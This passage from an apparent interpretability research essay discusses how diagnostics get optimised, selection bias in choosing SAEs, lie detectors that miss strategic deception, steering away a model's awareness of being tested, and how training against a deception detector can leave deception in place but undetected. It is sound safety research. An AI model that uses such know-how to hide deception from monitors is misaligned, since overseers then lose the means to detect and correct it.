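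The time and compute required depend mainly on whether authors have to test their assumptions or only state them. Completing a one-page checklist takes little time, but repeating a circuit search many times takes a lot of compute. A reasonable compromise would be to ask authors to state their assumptions and open alternatives in every paper, and to require demanding tests only when someone will rely on the claim for a safety decision.

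### Will researchers optimise the diagnostics?

Once a diagnostic affects publication or approval, researchers have a reason to improve the score itself. Several of the scores described earlier can rise even when the explanation is no better. For example, starting every SAE from the same directions increases agreement between runs, and allowing more active features can increase an attribution graph's replacement score.

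Choosing the SAE with the highest score exaggerates its quality, even when the choice is made honestly. Suppose the scores of 100 SAEs are the sum of true quality and random error, with equal variance. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the top SAE will score about 3.5 above average but its true quality will be only about 1.8 above average, so about half of its apparent advantage is luck. A second diagnostic with independent errors would reveal this, but only if the researcher hadn't also used it to choose the SAE.

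The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that judging methods by tasks has the same weakness. A lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal, and to test methods on different data.

Researchers can partly address this by tuning their method on one measure and drawing conclusions from another. In an audit like the one of Sonnet 4.5, they can adjust a steering vector until it reduces the model's awareness of being tested, but they shouldn't choose the vector by how much misaligned behaviour it produces. They can also report how many versions they tried and repeat the whole selection process on null models.

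These precautions don't protect a monitor that developers use as a training target. If they train a model until its deception detector stops flagging deception, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may represent deception in a way that the detector misses. In the earlier example, training against a detector that reads x₁ could reduce x₁ and leave x₂ unchanged. Deception could then continue undetected because of non-uniqueness that was harmless when the detector only observed the model.
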